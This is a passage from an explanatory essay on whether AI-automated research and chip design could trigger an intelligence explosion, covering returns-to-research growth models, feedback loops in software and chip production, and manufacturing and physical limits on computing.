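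François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain develops its abilities through a body, a culture and the problems it has to solve, and most of what a person can do comes from tools and knowledge that other people built. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little. He added that science already improves itself, with better instruments leading to better discoveries, yet its progress has been roughly steady even as the number of scientists has risen sharply.

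Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2013. He agreed that adding scientists brings surprisingly little progress, but blamed bureaucracy and the difficulty of sharing ideas, which might not affect machines. He also compared an AI to a civilisation thinking very fast in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than a single mind cut off from the world. The AI would have the surroundings Chollet had in mind, or at least a written record of them.

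Both are partly right about chip design. Verkor's agents had manuals, a layout kit and a trusted simulator. Without these, they could not have found their own mistakes. A design agent can start with tools and documentation that people have already made, so it doesn't need to repeat the work that produced them. But when it reaches a problem that no simulator covers, somebody has to build a new test, which often requires slow physical measurements.

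### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Showing that machines can do a single task well takes different evidence from showing that they can complete a whole project or choose which projects to pursue. Machines already beat people at some single tasks. They have found smaller adders and faster kernels, though their advantage shrinks where experts have already worked hard. The length of the tasks they can complete is also growing quickly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that in 2022, AI systems could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, with a 50% success rate. At the same success rate, they could complete 40-minute tasks in 2024 and 12-hour tasks in early 2026.

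A whole project is much harder, because errors accumulate. Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks, or about three working weeks for one person. If each task succeeds half the time and nobody checks the results, the project will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If a reliable test catches each failure, the machine can try again, and will need an average of 20 attempts to finish all ten tasks. Reliable tests can therefore make an unreliable designer useful. But some steps in real projects have no quick test, such as agreeing what the chip is for, and some faults appear only when the parts are combined. VerCore and Redwood are encouraging examples of AI doing most of a project, but neither had been sent to a fab when its makers announced it.

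The evidence that automated design could outpace human engineers is weakest for choosing what to build. A simulator could compare some of the choices OpenAI's architects made for Jalapeño, such as the type of memory, but it couldn't predict which models people would want to run when the chip was ready. Companies find that out by making a chip and using it, and if each attempt takes two years, ten attempts take twenty years. Good's ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, be better than people at such decisions, but a system that has only learned to improve circuits might never get enough practice at making them.

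## Could improvements in design feed on themselves?

A program that improves its own code, or the chips it runs on, works faster after each success, but it also uses up the easiest improvements. Economists have a standard model of these opposing effects, based on one that Charles Jones published in 1995. Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion is about the value of one parameter in this model.

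### The growth equation

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of calculations a chip can do for a dollar, and let S be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

g = c × S^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can divide up the work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the technology advances.

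Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research, or the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts 200 people working for a year as twice the cumulative input of 100. It uses the cumulative total because a technology builds on all the earlier work, and doubling the staff overnight doesn't double the technology's level.

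While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies hire. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of what happens if AI does all the research instead, in which better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers. If S rises in proportion to A, A's growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

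The table shows the time in months for successive doublings when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | First ten together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 642 | No limit |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 75 | 110 |
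| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 40 | 41 |

Ten doublings make a technology about 1,000 times as good. That would take 53 years if r is 0.7 and just over three years if r is 2. But progress accelerates only gently if r is 1.2, so an estimate slightly above 1 doesn't by itself imply an explosion within months.

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real technology can do this, so the model must stop holding at some limit, probably early, because it leaves out delays. The sixth doubling would take 2.1 months, but Davidson and colleagues say it takes about three months to train a leading AI model. Some software improvements don't require training a new AI model and could arrive sooner.

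Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the computers they improve is a more extreme case of the same model. In his example, β is zero, so better chips never become harder to find.

The value of λ affects how quickly growth speeds up, though not whether it does. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 2, the first three doublings take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the whole series takes 75 months instead of 41. The difficulty of dividing up research could therefore delay a singularity, the point at which such a model reaches infinity.

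Growth of this kind has happened before. Davidson and colleagues point out that the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm. Population growth has slowed since then, so even a long run of shrinking doubling times can end.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

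Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published that analysis alongside Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Both papers apply the model to three feedback loops. The percentages in the table are the authors' rough odds that each loop would speed up on its own once AI had fully automated it, if regulation and other human obstacles did not interfere.

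| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Estimated r | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and other code | About 3 months to train a model | About 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Do the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt fabs and produce enough new chips | About 4, or somewhat lower | 65% |
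| Chip production | Build and run fabs with robots | Years to build a fab | Above 1 | 80% |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first. AI companies can watch their own programmers at work, generate the training data they need, and get results quickly. Chip technology would probably come later, because much of its knowledge passes from expert to apprentice, its tasks are more varied, and many of its experiments use physical equipment. Chip production would come last, because it also needs capable robots.

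The estimate for chip production is based on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which makes r equal to 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r, while scarce raw materials would lower it. This loop depends on growth in the whole industrial base as well as on better designs.

When several loops run together, their values of r add up. Suppose research effort grows by 10% in a year, software has an r of 0.7 and chip technology has an r of 0.6. Software then improves by about 7% and chips by about 6%. Both improvements increase the number of AI researchers a company can run, so research effort grows by about 13% in the next round. Growth speeds up, which would not happen with either loop alone.

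This is why Davidson and colleagues give the combinations higher odds, 75% for software with chip technology and 90% for all three. The odds would rise more if the loops were independent, but some problems would weaken all of them. For example, no loop would be strong if extra intelligence added little to research. Adding the values also assumes that new chips are available as soon as they are designed, which fab delays prevent. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the loops outside software may take five to 20 years rather than a few months.

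A more mathematical version came a year later in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models research sectors that make each other more productive, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This suggests that modest automation elsewhere could make up for a weak software loop. But the simulation is simple, and it assumes the hardest part, complete automation of software research.

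### What Moore's law implies about chips

The high estimate for chip technology is based on decades of data. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found that the doubling of transistor density described by Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

When a technology and the effort behind it both grow steadily, S^λ × A^(−β) stays constant, so r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. Transistor density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which makes 21.5 doublings. An 18-fold rise in research effort is 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

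People often cite the same data as evidence of severely diminishing returns, and in one sense they are right. Density grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the average researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

But each doubling of chip density required only about 14% more researchers than the last, since 1.14 to the power of 21.5 is roughly 18. Better chips didn't produce more human researchers, so companies had to hire about 7% more every year. If doubling computing power doubled the number of AI researchers, each doubling would supply 100% more researchers, while the next would need only 14% more. Growth would then speed up even though output per researcher kept falling.

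Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5, for calculations per dollar rather than density. They cut it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, then double it to 6 because more computing power allows companies to train more capable AI. They reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and reduce it again, by an unstated amount, because experts see physical limits approaching. These adjustments are judgements, but r would have to fall a long way to drop below 1.

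A more serious problem is that Moore's law measures much more than design. Transistors shrank largely because of manufacturing research, including new machines and materials that engineers had to test in fabs. A layout program or an agent that writes RTL has to use whatever transistors the fab can make. So an r of 5 for all chip research is weak evidence about AlphaChip or Design Conductor, whose kind of work could run out of improvements much sooner. It supports the larger loop only if AI can also do the manufacturing research and the laboratories and test wafers keep up.

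### Why the estimates for software are close to 1

Software doesn't have to be manufactured in a fab, so many people expect its feedback loop to start first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which implies an r above 1. In that case, the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

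Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists the published estimates and adds a new one. These are some of the main ones:

| Estimate | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
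| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the language-model estimate from Ho and Whitfill has a range entirely above 1. Even the growth rate of software efficiency, the numerator of r, is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite studies in which the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year. If research effort triples every year, those figures give values of r from 0.4 to 2.1. The studies don't all measure the same thing, since some cover only the first stage of training, but whether the model predicts a slowdown or an explosion depends on which one is used.

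The denominator of r is uncertain too. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at AI companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Those companies were also using far more computing power. If the extra computing produced part of the progress, r overstates how much adding only AI researchers would achieve.

### Experiments need computers as well as researchers

AI researchers test an idea by training models with it, so a company that doubles its researchers without buying more chips can't run twice as many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that a shortage of training data could slow progress in the same way.

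How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, research needs a fixed number of experiments per researcher, and extra researchers are useless without extra computing. Above 1, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, and a company then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing for experiments:

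| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.61 | 2.7 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 30 times as much |

With σ at 0.61, even an unlimited number of researchers could only triple output. A software explosion would then stall almost immediately unless experiments became cheaper.

Nobody knows the right value. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of computing and researchers. Tadepalli says such estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

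Tadepalli's own 2026 calculation uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but here σ describes how well one research task can replace another. The value comes from an existing model of automation rather than a new measurement. The calculation leaves out computing for experiments, so a shortage of such computing could prevent an explosion even where Tadepalli's model predicts one.

Supporters of the loop can reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new method trains a model with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This works only if the experiments can stay the same size. If researchers must test each idea on a model nearly as large as the latest one, the experiments grow with the models and the saving disappears. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments must grow in this way. They also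 cite a study in which efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that small experiments would miss some of the gains.

AI might also learn more per experiment by choosing better ones. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This advantage is too small to replace a hundredfold increase in the number of experiments.

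Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson's range for r is 1 to 4 when they simply compare growth rates. Davidson and colleagues give the range as 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited experiments, so its lower half now implies a slowdown or growth that barely speeds up.

To narrow this down, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which AI companies give their teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

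### The tasks left to people

The model also assumed that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing power, while people concentrate on the rest. Tadepalli shows that research output can then rise by at most a factor of

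(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

If α is 90% and no task can replace another, the limit is 10, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.61, the limit is about 370, because a company can make up for slow human work with much more of everything else. This is why people can agree that AI will soon do 90% of AI research and still disagree about whether that would cause an explosion.

Tadepalli's main criticism of the standard model is that it treats many weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Taken literally, the model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing.

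An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, but the others are still limited by how fast people work. If only capability improves, the same computers must cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing and total AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and combines this share with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. On these assumptions, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

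The resulting return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, as in the table of software estimates. Both must be above 1. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, only the return for capability was above 1.

The 49% figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it and relies on 96 software and research tasks with clear results. Deciding which research is worth doing, or noticing that a promising result is wrong, might take a person only an hour and still be hard to automate.

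Progress could also speed up and then stall if AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to test, as with the kernels and adders that automated design has already improved. AI might therefore speed up progress in its own software and in much of mathematics without speeding up the wider economy in the same way.

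### Why past returns may not last

All these estimates use the past to predict a process that has not yet happened. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data, and they can't make those gains again. Some of the remaining programs are also close to a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, was an improvement of this kind.

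Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low apples, but the higher ones need a taller robot or a person. On this view, running more copies of the same agent soon stops helping, and further progress depends on more capable agents.

METR has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a heavily optimised version, and their contributions were small. This was a hard starting point, but an automated researcher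 at a leading company would also have to start from software that experts had already improved.

Growth can speed up for a while even if r eventually falls. Davidson and colleagues accept that any acceleration is only part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Their argument depends on r staying above 1 for enough doublings to matter. AI systems doing research could also find kinds of improvement that people have missed, which would raise r. Past data can't rule this out, because people made nearly all the improvements it records.

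### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume an r of 1, with both software efficiency and research effort tripling every year. For the loop to sustain itself under these assumptions, research effort would have to double by the time the score had risen 4.5 points, or grow by about 15% per point.

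Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point.

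This is the most direct estimate of the loop's present strength, and it suggests that the loop can't yet sustain itself. But the conclusion depends heavily on r. If software efficiency is improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. A 9% gain would then be enough, but a 4% gain would not.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth reflects how useful OpenAI expects the agents to be, but it measures research input, not output. If research effort has risen sharply and software has not improved any faster, r is lower than the older data suggest.

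### Whether AI has made AI progress faster

Companies now publish several measures of AI's effect on their own research, and the results differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In METR's survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

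These results can all be true. Lines of code measure volume, and a longer program isn't necessarily better. Even if engineers did write code eight times as fast, Amdahl's law would limit the effect on research as a whole. A company that reports no doubling could still be moving 50% faster because of AI.

Surveys are weak evidence on this question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, cites METR's own research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A METR trial in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

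Tests of what AI can do don't answer the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up its own development. The company has since sorted its research work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. According to Tadepalli, it published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't use the ratings to test a model of the loop.

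*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that most of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Two of the researchers behind Cunningham and colleagues' estimate are similarly cautious, writing in a research note published by METR (2026) that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

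The most useful missing number is probably the rate at which leading AI systems are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies could work out the rate from their own training records, but public estimates rely mostly on older or openly available systems.

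## How quickly can better designs become more computing power?

A better chip design adds computing power only after a fab has made the chips, someone has packaged them with memory, and a data centre has room and electricity for them. The growth model leaves out these steps and counts the design as extra computing power as soon as it is finished. AI can shorten parts of this process, but designing chips ten times as fast doesn't produce ten times as many of them.

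### From a finished design to a data centre

A fab builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the same design. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, print a pattern on it by projecting light from a mask, and etch the pattern into the surface. Davidson and colleagues say that a fab can start printing a new design within weeks, but the wafers still have to go through every layer. TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, reports 87 days of inventory in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This is only a rough guide to production time, because inventory also includes raw materials and finished goods, but it is consistent with the months that first samples usually take.

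The chips then need testing and packaging. An AI chip's package joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed rival suppliers. TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items.

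Memory was also in demand. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says ASML, the Dutch maker of circuit-printing machines, expected its sales of equipment for memory factories to rise by about 75% in 2026. HBM stacks also include a base chip, which TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists among the products that use its 3-nanometre process. Memory and processors therefore compete for some of the same wafers, and a better processor design can't relieve that shortage.

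Electricity is also a limit, although Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that data centres use 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI chips only 0.1% to 0.3%. The difficulty is probably getting enough power to one site on time, which Shan and colleagues identified as OpenAI's main constraint. Wei said TSMC checks progress on its customers' data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

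Better designs help most directly when power is the constraint. A 100-megawatt site can run about 143,000 chips that draw 700 watts each, ignoring cooling and other equipment. If a new design did the same work at 500 watts, the site could run 200,000 chips and do 40% more work without a new power station. But a fab would first have to make all 200,000 new chips.

### Building and equipping a fab

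In April 2026, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. A fab approved in October 2026 might reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but didn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, so fitting out and starting up a completed building can evidently take more than a year.

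Money and urgency can bring these dates forward a little. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC moved the planned start of this stage of its Arizona production from 2028 to 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC was doubling the pace at which it added advanced capacity. A new manufacturing process takes longer. Wei estimated that developing one, building the capacity and reaching full production takes five to seven years.

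Such long delays also make manufacturers cautious. TSMC has to decide how much capacity to build for 2029 using forecasts from customers who all expect to do well. Wei said he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that their combined forecasts were not accurate. If AI designed excellent chips in 2027, manufacturers would still have to make them in factories planned years earlier.

Advanced fabs also need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 of the standard type, planned 30% more for 2027 (about 85) and was considering another 30% for 2028 (roughly 105 to 110). This is fast growth for such complicated equipment, but at 30% a year, annual output takes 2.6 years to double.

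dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive as saying that the company's planned supply of chipmaking equipment for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to add more. TSMC had said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its own expansion. Both statements could be true, since TSMC arranges its equipment well in advance and a shortage might mainly affect other chipmakers.

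### How much time faster design can save

In this example, a chip generation takes 24 months, of which design takes 15 and manufacture, packaging, testing and installation take nine. The table shows the effect of speeding up design alone.

| Speed of design | Design time (months) | Whole generation (months) |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 15 | 24 |
| 2 times as fast | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.5 |
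| 100 times as fast | 0.15 | 9.15 |
| Instant | 0 | 9 |

Making design ten times as fast saves 13.5 months, but another tenfold speedup saves less than a month and a half. Amdahl's law applies again when fabrication time is included, so no improvement in design can bring the total below nine months.

A company could release chips more often than this by overlapping generations. If each design took six weeks, the company could send a new one to the fab every six weeks. But it would have sent six more by the time the first chip was running, so none of the six could benefit from what engineers learned by using that chip. A better simulator would reduce this problem but not remove it.

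Successive designs would also have to share a manufacturing process. TSMC began high-volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and plans to start with its successor, A14, in 2028. At 10.5 months per generation, two or three generations would use the same transistors, and the later ones would have to rely on better architecture and layout. A14 should cut power by 25% to 30% at the same speed, allowing 33% to 43% more work per watt. If every new process brought a similar gain after a similar wait, doubling efficiency through better transistors alone would take about four to seven years.

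Designers can't prepare for a new manufacturing process entirely on their own, either. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, Wei says that customers need two to three years to learn how to design a complex chip for a new process. During that time they work closely with the manufacturer, which is still adjusting the process. Design agents could shorten the customers' share of this work, but they would still have to wait for test chips.

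### Existing chips, new designs and new fabs

An AI system that improved computing could improve the performance of existing chips within days or months through new software. New chip designs would take many months to produce in existing fabs, and new fabs would take years to build.

Software improvements can take effect quickly because one program can run on every suitable chip as soon as it is ready. This is how OpenAI could raise Jalapeño's throughput so quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that some improvements made after a model's main training help as much as 5 to 30 times more computing power would. They suggest that AI could test some improvements of this kind in a day.

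A new chip design improves only the chips that fabs make from then on. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips has grown at the same rate, fabs need about a year to make as many as already exist. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, the total doubles every year, and all production switches at once to a design that is twice as fast. Computing power, measured in old chips, would grow like this:

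| Months after the switch | Number of chips | Computing power with the old design | Computing power with the new design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 6 | 141 | 141 | 183 | 29% |
| 12 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 24 | 400 | 400 | 700 | 75% |
| 36 | 800 | 800 | 1,500 | 88% |

The better design has therefore delivered half of its benefit after a year. A single company could move faster by buying a large share of the new chips. Davidson and colleagues similarly point out that AI companies could devote more of their chips to training their most advanced models. But this would concentrate the new computing power without increasing the total.

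Chipmakers can raise production without building new fabs. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, and it plans to close two older fabs and use the space to support advanced production. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. These measures avoid some of the wait for a new building, but each fab has a limited amount of old equipment to convert.

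### Where AI could speed up manufacturing

Mask computation is the part of manufacturing most like the searches that already work well. Light blurs the tiny features of an advanced chip as it prints them, so software distorts the pattern on the mask until the printed result comes out right. A computer can simulate the light and score each candidate mask without using a wafer. Faster mask computation would let production start sooner, but the wafers would take just as long to go through the fab.

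A fab can get more usable chips from each wafer by raising its yield, the share of chips that work. TSMC reported a yield of almost 90% for a 256-megabit test memory made with its A14 process. If faults occur at random, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of chips with ten times that memory's area would work. Halving the number of faults would raise this to about 59%, giving about 70% more working chips from the same wafers. Eliminating every fault would give a one-time increase of only 2.9-fold. Real gains would probably be smaller, because manufacturers can often sell a large chip with its faulty parts switched off.

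Process development is harder to speed up. Engineers choose a recipe of materials, temperatures and gases, run wafers through the fab and measure the results. AI could help by choosing better experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed. If finding a good recipe took 20 rounds of one month each, halving the number of rounds would save ten months, but analysing each result instantly might save only a few days per round.

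Published measurements of AI's effect on manufacturing are much harder to find than those for circuits and kernels. *Financial performance* lists several uses of AI at ASML, such as diagnosing machine faults, planning the order of production steps, and predicting how outside conditions affect a wafer, since a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. But it gives no figures for the gains. ASML (2025) says its partnership with the AI company Mistral is meant to make its machines more productive and improve its customers' yields.

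Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shrink. In their fastest scenario, AI software improves at least a millionfold within months, and these systems then find much quicker ways to make chips and build fabs. They argue that the quickest parts of the work will be automated first and will help shorten the rest. For example, Nvidia can change a chip design much sooner than ASML can put a new idea into practice, because ASML has to build a machine and install it in a fab.

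This is possible, and nobody has tested it with AI of that ability, but industry experience so far gives it little support. Chipmakers have used ever better computers for decades, yet Wei says a new process now takes five to seven years because the technology keeps getting more complex. An AI system would have to reverse that trend using machines and test wafers that are slow to produce.

### How much more efficient transistors can become

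Even without any delays, physical limits would eventually stop chips from improving. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present type of transistor circuit, called CMOS, could go. They divided the energy for one calculation between switching transistors and charging the wires that connect them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

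Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per calculation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of wire for each switch, and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy lost in the wires by three quarters. But at very low voltages, transistors no longer switch off cleanly, so they waste energy through leakage.

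Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range. For a simple 4-bit calculation, N is between 30 and 3,000, and V is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts in 2023 chips. With the middle value of every range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so improving the transistors alone would leave about half the energy use unchanged.

A simulation across all the ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit calculations per joule for the limit. Adjusted for precision, this is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Ho and colleagues summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50-fold to 1,000-fold. Chips newer than the H100 have presumably achieved some of this improvement. The estimate also excludes optical links, carbon nanotubes and memory that does calculations itself, any of which might raise the limit.

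This limit would eventually restrict how far the price of computing could fall, too. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. At that efficiency, even free chips would make computing only 11 times cheaper, because the electricity bill would remain.

### Landauer's limit

A more basic limit comes from erasing information. If an AND gate outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that losing one bit in this way must release at least

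E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 K, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value of kT before multiplying by ln 2, but the difference is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

Forethought uses this limit to estimate how far chips could improve with entirely new technology. It assumes that an 8-bit calculation erases about ten bits, which would allow roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so the limit is about three million times higher.

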